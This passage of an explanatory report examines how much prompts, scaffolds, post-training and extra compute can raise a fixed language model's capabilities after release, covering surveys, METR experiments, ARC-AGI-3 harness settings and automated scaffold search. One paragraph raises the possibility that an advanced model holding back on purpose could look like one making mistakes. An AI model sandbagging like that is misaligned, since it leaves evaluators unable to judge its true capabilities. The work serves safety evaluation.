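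The two arguments are also less independent than this comparison suggests. Step-by-step prompting and some other techniques help only models above a certain size, so a technique that did nothing for one model may work on a larger successor. Testers who had dismissed the technique would then miss a gain that depended on both scale and prompting.

### From "sudden" to "unnoticed"

Anderljung and colleagues treat both kinds of surprise as one "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". They first describe abilities that improve suddenly with scale, then add that enhancements after deployment can also cause jumps that nobody had accounted for. In a summary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, they make the two points in consecutive sentences and draw a single conclusion, without saying which kind of surprise better supports it. Discussing the two together makes sense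 because a developer has to guard against both, but it also makes them easy to confuse.

An argument about unpredictable abilities can shift from comparing small and large models to comparing one model before and after somebody tries something new. For example, a speaker might say that three-digit addition appeared suddenly as GPT-3 models grew, and that nobody could have predicted it from the small versions. The speaker might then switch to the second comparison by saying that nobody knew the large model could add until someone tried, and that today's models may therefore have dangerous abilities that nobody has noticed.

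Some careful writers come close to making this shift. Wei's list of reasons why emergent abilities are notable begins with the difficulty of predicting them from smaller models and ends with the many tasks that nobody has tested. Clark used the phrase "capability overhang" to comment on abilities that had emerged in larger models, but Anderljung and colleagues cite it when they describe users who discover better prompts for an existing model. Popular accounts can go further. CSET quotes *60 Minutes* as saying that some AI systems were "teaching themselves" unexpected skills, which was never part of any scientific definition of emergence.

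The confusion can also falsely reassure people who hear that researchers have "debunked" emergence and conclude that deployed models have no unexpected abilities left to find. The mirage paper compares models of different sizes and doesn't address how much a new prompt or scaffold could add to any one of them. Accurate forecasts of large models' abilities from small ones would weaken the argument from scale, but weakening the argument from enhancement would take evidence that skilled people kept trying to improve on models' release scores and gained little.

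### Explaining abilities by prompting

*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) examines tasks that models were not explicitly trained to do. The University of Bath announced the study, which it said involved thousands of experiments, under the title *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024). The researchers concluded that memory, skill with language and in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task from worked examples in the prompt, can together account for both what models can do and where they fail. For example, models can answer questions about social situations without specific training. Earlier researchers had suggested that the models "know" about such situations, but the team attributed the results to in-context learning.

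Three of the same researchers later examined instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models and compared them with base models (models that have had only pretraining) that were given solved examples in the prompt. The two groups' scores were correlated. On tasks from BIG-Bench, which were unlike the tuning material, the tuned models could not solve anything that the base models could not solve with examples. The researchers infer that tuning extends abilities that come from pretraining but does not create fundamentally new ones.

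The researchers find this account reassuring. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, who worked on both studies, describes the fear that larger models will solve new kinds of problem that nobody can predict, and so acquire hazardous abilities such as reasoning and planning. If models only seem to gain new abilities this way because they are following examples and instructions, the apparent gains are not evidence of independent reasoning. And if a model cannot master a new skill without explicit instruction, people can control what it learns. Tayyar Madabushi still warns of fake news and fraud, and Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, says the results do not mean "that AI is not a threat at all".

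This reasoning applies to a model that develops dangerous aims or plans by itself. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a malicious user can supply the explicit instructions. The announcement also described larger models as highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills, a forecast that has proved wrong. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested an Anthropic model on a simulated attack on a corporate network. According to Riegler and colleagues, it was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In-context learning may still explain what earlier models could do, but it could not be used to predict the limits of later ones.

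Explaining an ability by prompting also changes when it can surprise people. Lu and colleagues criticise the view that abilities emerge unexpectedly when a developer trains a model above some threshold of size. On their account, a model can do a task as soon as pretraining ends, provided that someone gives it suitable examples or instructions. Testers who know how to do that can find the ability before release. Researchers have known since 2020 that worked examples help, so testers of later models should have included them.

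Under this explanation, the gains from a technique that nobody has invented yet still come as a surprise, only later. Step-by-step prompting works entirely through the prompt, but GPT-3's first testers could not have used it because it had not been invented. The explanation also leaves uncertainty about scale. Bigoulaeva and colleagues write that a base model can learn from examples in this way only if it is "sufficiently large", so a forecaster still has to work out how large that is for each kind of task.

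Their results suggest one way to make later gains more foreseeable. If instruction tuning cannot make a model more capable than its base version is with good examples, testers can estimate the most that tuning will add without trying every version of it. So far the evidence for such a limit comes from small models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, which the researchers tuned on a selection of 37 language tasks. They did not examine tools, scaffolds or long computation. If someone established a similar limit for those, testers would not need a list of future techniques, and the argument from enhancement would be much weaker.

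## The view that later gains are modest and can be bounded

In online comments on Alfour's post in autumn 2025, several people doubted that released models had much untapped ability. Some also thought testers could set a rough upper limit on whatever remained without knowing which techniques people would find. The commenters offered many of their comments as guesses, but together these form a direct case against the argument from enhancement.

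### Training that already brings abilities out

The first argument for this view is that developers now train models with reinforcement learning, which can produce before release some of the gains that users would otherwise find through prompting. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Suppose a new model solves a certain type of programming problem once in fifty tries because it rarely runs its code before submitting it. A skilled user might notice this and write a prompt telling the model to run the code every time. Reinforcement learning can instil the same habit without anyone noticing the problem, since attempts that include it succeed more often. If the developer has done this before release, the user's prompt will add little.

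The commenter who made this argument most fully thought that developers had elicited much more of the easily reached ability since GPT-4. Another commenter pointed out that xAI had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. The argument applies only to tasks similar to those in training, and only to attempts that use about as much computation as training allowed.

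Even on those tasks, training may not reach a model's best performance, and Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". It notes that a model might do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations, and that fine-tuning on demonstrations may need too many examples. These objections apply less to reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works, but it has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds at a task.

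In reply to the argument, one commenter suggested that present methods would probably fail on sufficiently advanced models. They might fail gradually, so the overhang could grow without anyone noticing, and a model that was holding back might look like one that was making mistakes. The commenter presented this as a new and tentative idea.

### An upper limit from trained tasks

Many real jobs have no answer key, so developers cannot easily use them for reinforcement learning. The first commenter granted that models might be capable of much more on such jobs than they show, but proposed a way to put an upper bound on the gap. Testers would measure how well the model does on the kinds of task it was trained on, then assume that better elicitation could make it just as good at the jobs without an answer key.

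Suppose a model completes 70% of programming tasks that take a skilled person four hours, but only 20% of jobs of the same length that involve dealing with suppliers and customers. The tester assumes that somebody will eventually find prompts and tools that raise the second figure to 70%. If the model would still be safe at that level, the tester doesn't need to know what those prompts and tools are, which would answer the objection that nobody can list future techniques in advance.

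The method requires matching different kinds of tasks by difficulty, which the commenter admitted was not trivial. It also assumes that the model is not inherently better at the messy task than at the trained one. A language model has been trained on far more chemistry text than any chemist has read, for instance, and might be better at some task that draws on that knowledge than at programming. The commenter considered that better elicitation might reveal narrow superhuman abilities, but said that this hadn't really happened so far.

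The limit is also reassuring only while models are fairly weak on the trained tasks. In 2025 the commenter thought it would often be low enough not to be too scary. Since then a model has completed all 32 steps of the simulated network attack described earlier. If testers assume a model might perform that well on other dangerous tasks, the method gives them a reason to take precautions.

The same commenter, who thought the overhang had not grown, made an exception for biological weapons, one of the areas that matter most. They thought it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation effort could make models much more helpful to someone building such a weapon, which would make open-weight models more dangerous than they appear. Another participant objected that a rough limit on later gains may be useful but cannot provide high assurance, because the danger lies in possibilities that nobody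 has thought of.

### Work that nobody is paid to improve

Companies earn a great deal from programming tools, so they have worked hard to improve them. One commenter guessed that Anthropic had put at least ten times as many hours into the scaffold of Claude Code, its programming agent, as others had put into the scaffolds of Vending-Bench and AI Village. Vending-Bench tests whether a model can run a simulated vending-machine business, and AI Village lets models pursue open-ended goals on computers. Agents in both projects lose track of their task or spend a long time on irrelevant problems. The commenter saw such errors much less often in Claude Code, and thought the other agents would also benefit from splitting a job among several copies of the model, as Claude Code does.

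Anthropic's *Project Vend* offers some support. The company had a model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model announced that it would abolish discount codes, then brought them back within days. Its worst loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. Anthropic judged that many of the mistakes were "very likely" due to a lack of scaffolding, meaning more careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools.

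For a second phase, Anthropic improved the agent's web search and browser and added new parts to the system, including a chief executive. The shop then became profitable, according to The Decoder, although employees could still manipulate the agent and it made legal errors. But Anthropic had also replaced the original model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. To learn how much the tools contributed, it would have had to give them to the original model too. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much untapped ability that model had.

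Another commenter suggested that the contrast with programming may instead arise because models are worse at using a computer through its screen than at writing code. We could then infer little from Claude Code's success about what better scaffolds could do for the other agents. Both explanations can be partly right, and under either, strong results in programming are poor evidence that later gains will be small in work that developers have neglected.

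### What extra computation buys

The first commenter thought that spending as much on extra computation as a human worker would earn, or far more, might give a user roughly the abilities that ordinary users would have 6 to 12 months later, but that this would be too expensive for most purposes. The commenter based this on how existing methods improved with more computation, and on GPT-5 already being fairly expensive at its high reasoning setting. A critic replied that even if that setting was a sensible use of money, that didn't mean spending more would gain little. The AI Security Institute's experiments with token budgets are a more direct test.

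A lead of 6 to 12 months can be large. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, models a year ahead can complete tasks eight times as long. If a developer's safeguards depend on a model staying below a certain level of capability, a gain of that size could make a safe model dangerous.

The high cost deters some users more than others. A business has little reason to pay more for an AI agent than for an employee, but a government that wants to break into a foreign network may have no employee who can do the job. The cost also falls as chips and software improve, so an attack that is too expensive when a model is released may be affordable two years later. By then, newer models may be able to do it for even less. The old model's untapped ability would then matter less to overall risk, but the original safety assessment would still have been wrong.

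### Developers' training and outsiders' scaffolds

Alfour argued that companies would not build programming tools such as Claude Code and Cursor if scaffolds didn't matter. One commenter doubted this and cited SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of the problems with a minimal scaffold that let it type commands, and 74% with a fuller set-up. The commenter also doubted that any scaffold could add more than Anthropic had gained by moving from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.

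According to this commenter, METR worked hard to raise scores on its own tests and beat many commercial scaffolds of the time, though some of those were worse than very basic scaffolds. The commenter said METR still gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training, and took this as some evidence that even the best scaffold available three years later would not have drastically changed the results.

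Later scores on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of the problems, also show how much a model can do with little help. Willison reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% with only a command line. A scaffold could add at most about 23 percentage points to that score, but this limit exists only because the test's maximum score is 100%. The test is also narrow. By Willison's count, 231 of the 500 problems come from the web framework Django. Scaffolds may add little to tasks of this kind because developers have trained their models on so many of them.

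The same model, Opus 4.5, gained a great deal from a new scaffold on CORE-Bench, a different kind of test in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents under the same conditions, had published a score for the model. Within about a week, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, found that a scaffold using Claude Code did far better than theirs and told the team. They checked the results for three days and confirmed them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Part of the improvement came from correcting errors in the marking, but the team still described the difference between the scaffolds as drastic. A competent group of testers had therefore greatly underestimated the model.

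The commenter who doubted the value of scaffolds was more worried about post-training. Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, were released publicly in late 2024. The commenter accepted that the success of these models had revealed an overhang in post-training, and did not know how much of it remained. This is a large concession, because if a new way of training could bring out so much from the pretrained models of 2024, another might do the same for those of 2025.

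The concession matters less for hosted models, because the developer can test any retrained version before releasing it. But outsiders can retrain open-weight models, so if post-training adds more capability than scaffolds do, unexpected gains are still possible and are likely to come from retraining.

### The test with older models

One commenter suggested applying Alfour's claim to past models. If models have large untapped abilities, could the best ones from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier have matched those of autumn 2025 with the best possible elicitation? Nobody in the discussion gave an example of an older model that had done so.

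Nina Panickssery saw no substantial overhang of unused capability, and asked for an example of a useful task that current models could do in theory but that nobody had managed to get them to do. Panickssery excluded methods that needed enormous amounts of computation because they would be too inefficient. Panickssery had seen models fail to fix difficult bugs or answer questions about unfamiliar code with complicated logic, and these looked like failures of intelligence that a scaffold could do little about. Panickssery also argued that many successful prompts contain detailed instructions for one particular task, so some of the credit belongs to the person who wrote them.

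The last point matters less for measuring a model's danger than for measuring its intelligence. If an expert writes a detailed prompt that lets a novice use a model to carry out an attack, the novice can do something new, whether the skill came from the expert or the model. The expert might also need to write the prompt only once, since other people can copy it.

Alfour answered the request by listing methods, including better prompts, fine-tuning and sampling, but did not name a task. Alfour predicted that in three years people would know much more about what to do with models, even if nobody could give an example now. Alfour argued that someone's failure to think of an example is informative only if they have tried hard to get more out of models, or have followed people who tried and failed. This is a fair reply about the evidence, but it makes Alfour's claim hard to test before the three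 years have passed.

The fact that no old model has caught up with newer ones is somewhat better evidence, though few people have tried to make one do so. A later forum post on the limits of elicitation estimated that the field spends a little under a year on each pretrained model, and only a few months on each leading version of it. The writer thought the last model whose abilities had been fully explored was BERT, a 2018 language model that thousands of researchers studied for years.

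A proper test would give a skilled team a year or more with an old model and a set of unseen tasks. The team would have to avoid fine-tuning the model on newer models' answers, which could give it abilities it did not have before. The result could matter even if the old model fell short of the current level. If it had scored just below a danger threshold at release, a gain of half a generation could take it over that threshold.

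### Small gains and foreseeable gains

People who think later gains are manageable may mean that the gains are small, or that they are large but foreseeable. Panickssery argued for the first claim, and the proposed limit from trained tasks supports the second. In the example above, a rise from 20% to 70% on dealing with suppliers would be a very large gain but still within the limit the tester had set.

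A small gain can also be larger than predicted. Suppose one developer predicts that later techniques will add between 15 and 40 percentage points to its model's score on a hacking test, and they add 30. Another developer predicts at most 5 points for its model, and the techniques add 12. If each model becomes dangerous 10 points above its score at release, both become dangerous, but only the first developer knew in advance that its model would need safeguards.

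Refuting the claim that gains are small would require showing that a new technique, at a reasonable cost, improved an unchanged model about as much as a new generation would. Results on CORE-Bench come close to showing this for one kind of scientific work. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 438*, took a similar view of hacking, writing that "we're in a cyber-AI capability overhang" and that abilities keep appearing when people try to elicit them. Such cases are evidence against a general claim that gains are small, but they don't establish whether anyone could have predicted the gains.

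Refuting the claim that gains are foreseeable would require forecasts written down in advance. In a separate online discussion of whether safety tests can work even in principle, one participant thought that nobody could guarantee a model's behaviour under all future elicitation, but that testers could predict a range of likely capabilities. For instance, they might name a score that they were 95% confident a model would never exceed. One model exceeding its limit would be weak evidence against the method, since this should happen about one time in twenty. Three models out of ten exceeding theirs would be strong evidence against it, because sound and independent limits would fail that often only about 1% of the time.

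The forum post on elicitation challenged the idea that anyone can yet set such limits. It considered the claim that a strong team, given four years and a tenth of a model's pretraining computation, could use the best existing models to automate 95% of current AI research tasks. The writer thought that most people who worry about AI risk would reject this claim, but that nobody had a way to show it was false. One reader replied that extrapolating trends, combined with serious effort, could give a fairly good idea of the answer, though it would not be easy. If that is right, researchers could work out a limit, but until they do, they can't be confident that gains will stay within it.

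## How much prompts, tools and scaffolds add to a fixed model

Ten points can be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another, so a new prompt that adds ten points to a model's score on a mathematics test and a web browser that adds ten on a test of factual knowledge may differ greatly in importance. To compare such gains, Davidson and colleagues convert each one into training compute. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to raise the score as much as the enhancement did.

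### Converting a gain into training compute

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C, spent as efficiently as possible, and measure its score p.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same compute, and measure the new score p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute a developer would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means that the enhanced model does as well as an ordinary one trained with five times the compute.

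Step 3 is the difficult one, because developers seldom train otherwise identical models at many sizes. Davidson and colleagues usually looked for a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger model without it, and took the ratio of their training compute as a lower limit on the enhancement's gain. For example, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 made 100 attempts at each school mathematics problem in a set, and a verifier chose the best. This beat the 175-billion-parameter version, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier improved results more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

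When no such pair existed, they estimated the gain from the trend in scores. In one case, researchers were improving a verifier for mathematics problems. The ordinary verifier had learned only from whether the final answers were right. The new one learned from people's judgements of every step, which raised the score by about 8 points. With the ordinary verifier, a model scored 52%, and another with about 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 72%. Davidson and colleagues assumed that each multiplication of compute by a given factor adds the same number of points. On that assumption, 20 points cost a factor of 200, and 8 points cost

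200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

The better feedback was therefore worth about eight times the training compute. The table gives this result with others from their survey.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
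| Step-by-step prompt | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Retrieval of similar text | More than 43 on one text-prediction test, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 times |
| Coding agent (LATS) | More than 10 on one programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | More than 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
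| Step-by-step feedback for a verifier | About 8 on one mathematics test | About 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Instruction training (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and several as much as using more than 20 times. The reported costs include computing but not labour, which can be the larger expense. The step-by-step feedback, for example, required 800,000 human judgements, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

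The survey is good evidence that cheap techniques could greatly improve the models of 2020 to 2023. But developers now routinely apply some of these techniques, such as instruction training, before release, so the survey's figures do not measure post-release gains alone.

### Why the largest figures are unreliable

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running their own experiments. Most of the results came from the papers that introduced each technique, whose authors had an incentive to choose tests that favored it. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a group.

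The formula is also very sensitive to how much a larger model would have helped. If 200 times more compute had raised the verifier's score by 5 points instead of 20, the same 8-point improvement would count as a compute-equivalent gain of 200^(8/5), or about 4,800. A very high gain can therefore occur because scaling does little for that test, even if the enhancement is no more useful.

The largest figure in the survey, 1,200,000, is for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Minerva generated many answers to each problem in MATH, the set of competition problems, and chose the most common one. Davidson and colleagues got the figure by fitting a straight line to scores against the logarithm of training compute. They called some of the resulting estimates implausibly high and concluded that scores probably do not follow a straight line. In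 a more believable direct comparison, fine-tuning alone let the version with 8 billion parameters beat the ordinary PaLM with 540 billion, which had taken about 67 times as much compute to train.

An inefficient larger model exaggerates the gain in a similar way. The figure for step-by-step prompting came from PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size and so scored lower than it should have. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models and found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions, the method failed because the larger model did worse than the smaller one, although the prompt still raised the larger model's score by more than ten points. The new tests involved less mathematics, which also explains part of the drop in gains.

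Some gains are real but limited to certain tasks. Toolformer's tools improved its results on tests of facts and arithmetic as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would, but they did not significantly improve translation, even though they included a translation system. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 reflects how often human judges preferred its answers, which is what its makers trained it to achieve.

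The method works least well for scaffolds. A model without tools cannot browse the web or operate laboratory equipment however long its developer trains it, so no value of C′ exists for these abilities. Davidson and colleagues could estimate the gain from LATS, a scaffold that explores several lines of action and returns to the promising ones, only because the test task was writing short programs, which a model can also do without a scaffold. On that task, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with worked examples.

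Forecasters also can't multiply the factors for individual techniques to predict their combined effect. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques in turn to a one-billion-parameter model for programming contests. Its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the steps lowered it slightly, and two of the others produced most of the gain. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns usually diminish in this way, and proposed that researchers look for a ceiling on the total gain.

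### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In an experiment it published in March 2024, METR avoided several of these problems by testing versions of one model on the same 195 tasks, which fell into 12 families. The tasks included repairing a server, building a small web service, answering difficult science questions with the help of the web, and making rough numerical estimates. METR had not used any of these tasks while developing its agents.

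The GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks with a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python programs. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% with the same scaffold. METR then raised the success rate to 38% without changing that version. It added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images, improved the prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at every step.

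OpenAI first released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the rise from 5% to 30% combines the effects of training before release and an update three months later. Only the last 8 points, from METR's scaffold, came entirely after release, and they are also the least certain. Each of the two estimates had a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If the estimates are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points, and METR reported that the gain was not statistically significant.

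By contrast, the developer's training had about as large an effect as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, but METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

There are reasons to doubt both numbers. METR's staff had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and more work would probably have raised its 5% and reduced the share that seemed to come from training. They had also included some families of tasks only after seeing an agent succeed at least once, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents of similar ability. But METR may also have underestimated the possible gains, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and had left several obvious techniques untried. It also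 did not choose the tasks for how dangerous they were, and larger gains may have remained in dangerous areas that OpenAI had not worked on.

### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

By 2026 companies had put far more work into scaffolds than METR had in 2023. In February 2026 METR checked whether its tests were underestimating models by not using the programming agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It compared models' time horizons with and without these agents. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time.

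METR's usual scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, are general-purpose. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts and sees the result. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies compare the proposals so that the scaffold can carry out the best one. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct but has a better tool for editing files, and Claude Code uses extra copies of the model to search through code or plan. Codex and Claude Code both give the model much longer instructions than METR does, and their makers have tuned them for their own models.

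To check how much of any difference could be due to chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamplings of its results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamplings, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. This suggests Codex may have been worse than Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

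METR wondered whether it had stopped Claude Code too early, because the agent's score was still rising near the limit of 8 million tokens. Quadrupling the budget barely changed the time horizon. The run records suggested instead that the products are designed for use with a person watching. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, noticed that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs it wasted limited queries on a script that failed to print the answers.

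All four scaffolds let the model run commands, read the results and try again, so the comparison measures how much further refinement adds to a scaffold that already works. It does not show that a model would do as well without a scaffold, but it is evidence against the idea that a large commercial effort on scaffolds must have made products perform much better than the same models do in ordinary tests. METR had also found no major improvement in less formal trials with three other models.

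The result is harder to reconcile with CORE-Bench, where the same model did far better with the same product, Claude Code, than with the testers' own scaffold. The two evaluations used different tasks and compared Claude Code with different scaffolds. A product can be much better than one competent team's scaffold and no better than another's, and finding out requires running both the product and the scaffold.

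### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 provides a striking recent example of a set-up that held a model back. The test consists of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, runs every model in the same plain scaffold so that differences in score reflect differences between models.

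OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got an official score of only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which surprised the company. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute much of the low score to how the scaffold handled memory. After every action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a list of moves with brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest part.

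OpenAI changed one setting to keep the model's reasoning from turn to turn and another to replace old material with a summary instead of deleting it. On the public set of games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, gained even more from the same kind of change. It scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning and summarised long records, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold and reached 100% only with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that the model reached 100% only with the adapter.

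| Model and reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Reasoning kept and old text summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard scaffold, more reasoning effort made up for some of the lost memory, and Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference to the score. The adapter set-up was both better and cheaper, costing $18,817 at high effort compared with $40,705 for the standard run.

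The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the scaffold's contribution. Astra scored 62.7% in the plain scaffold, without the adapter. That is far above the 0.43% and 0.18% that ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports for two leading models from earlier in 2026. The two settings alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to no more than 38.3%. The last 37 points of Astra's score needed both the better model and the better set-up.

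OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning visible to them and already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so ordinary customers had the stronger version of the model from release. But an official who judged the model by its place on the public leaderboard would have thought it far weaker than the product already on sale.

### Letting software search for a better scaffold

METR's staff improved their scaffold by hand, trying a limited number of ideas. In 2026 several groups automated this work while leaving the model unchanged, which gives a better idea of how much improvement a thorough search can find.

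*Turbo Harness* (2026) describes the usual method of improving a scaffold as two nested loops. The inner loop runs an agent on a set of tasks and collects its scores, errors and a full record of its actions. The outer loop uses these to change the scaffold, and the process repeats. *Meta-Harness* (2026) introduced a method whose outer loop is a programming agent that reads the code and results of earlier scaffolds and writes new ones. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the fixed model improves its own scaffold without outside help. It sorts its failures into types and proposes limited edits, and the system keeps those that pass a test.

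The search works only if the agent in the outer loop can tell why an attempt failed. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) found that extra rounds and testing were wasted when the agent diagnosed failures poorly. Complete records of failures worked better than summaries, and a leading model proposed better changes than a weaker one. Without a log of past edits, the agent kept rediscovering similar fixes.

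Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, asked whether the scaffolds such a search produces help a model succeed more often at tasks it could already do occasionally, or let it do tasks it had never managed. Average accuracy can rise in either case, so Kim and colleagues ran each agent up to 128 times on every task and measured the share of tasks it solved at least once.

On LawBench, a model must predict the charges in a legal case. Using Meta-Harness to improve the scaffold of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, raised its single-attempt accuracy by 25 points. It then scored 16 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family, with the original scaffold. The lead shrank with more attempts and was gone by the eleventh. After 64 attempts, the small model had solved 56% of the cases at least once, and the large model had solved 60%.

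A tester who ran the original agent many times on release day, and looked for rare successes instead of the average, would have foreseen most of the later gain. With the original scaffold, the small model solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once in 64 attempts. With the new scaffold it solved 56, and 49 of those were cases it had already solved with the original.

This method gives less warning when a task needs information that the original scaffold never obtains. One HotpotQA question, about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, required facts from two separate passages. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the passage on George Litto in 128 attempts. The model replied that the text did not mention the producer. The improved scaffold instead searched for the name it had just found. It retrieved the passage in 125 attempts and answered correctly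 in 122. Running the original agent a thousand times would probably have shown nothing, although someone who read the records might have noticed the useless search.

On the full HotpotQA test, the improved scaffolds let Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, beat a 32-billion-parameter model on a single attempt. They helped much less on the questions that the test's makers labelled hard. After 128 attempts, the smaller model had solved 71% of these with the original scaffold and 71% to 73% with the improved ones, while the larger model had solved 78%. None of the 40 scaffolds from one search matched the larger model on the hard questions.

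On AppWorld, in which an agent operates simulated phone and computer applications, the gain on hard tasks was larger. The improved scaffolds raised the share of these tasks that GPT-OSS-120B solved at least once in 128 attempts from 83% to between 89% and 92%. The same model also reached 92% with the original scaffold when the researchers set its reasoning effort to high. Someone with more computing power could therefore have solved much the same range of tasks without a new scaffold.

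These results also show that the compute-equivalent gain depends on how many attempts are counted. The LawBench scaffold improves performance more than switching from the small model to the large one when measured by single attempts, but less when measured by 64 attempts. Which measure matters depends on the danger. Someone who can repeat an attack and check whether it worked needs only one success, while someone with a single chance needs a reliable agent. The search by Kim and colleagues mostly improved reliability, at least on tasks where the agent could not look up new information.

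### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. In METR's 2024 experiment, AutoGPT, a popular agent of the time, and another group's version of ReAct both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. METR's final improvement would have looked considerably larger if it had used AutoGPT as the baseline. Many of the models in the survey by Davidson and colleagues also started without training in the skill that the enhancement supplied. METR's small differences fit the argument that techniques add less once developers have trained their models in the same skills. ARC-AGI-3 is a recent exception, but its standard scaffold left out something the model had been trained to rely on.

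A high starting score can also leave little room for improvement, as on SWE-bench Verified. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the small model often succeeded before any optimisation on Symptom2Disease, where the task is to diagnose a disease from a description of symptoms, so a better scaffold could raise the average only a little. Every system they tried eventually solved all the easy tasks in AppWorld. Once GPT-6 Astra scored over 98% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, researchers could no longer use those games to measure what a better scaffold might add.

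Gains from tuning a scaffold to particular problems may not carry over to others. Kim and colleagues optimised one scaffold for three sets of text-classification problems, then used it unchanged on three new sets. On a single attempt, it brought small improvements in two of the new sets. After 64 attempts, it had solved fewer problems than the original scaffold in all three. A search that tries dozens of scaffolds on the same questions will favour some that suit only those questions.

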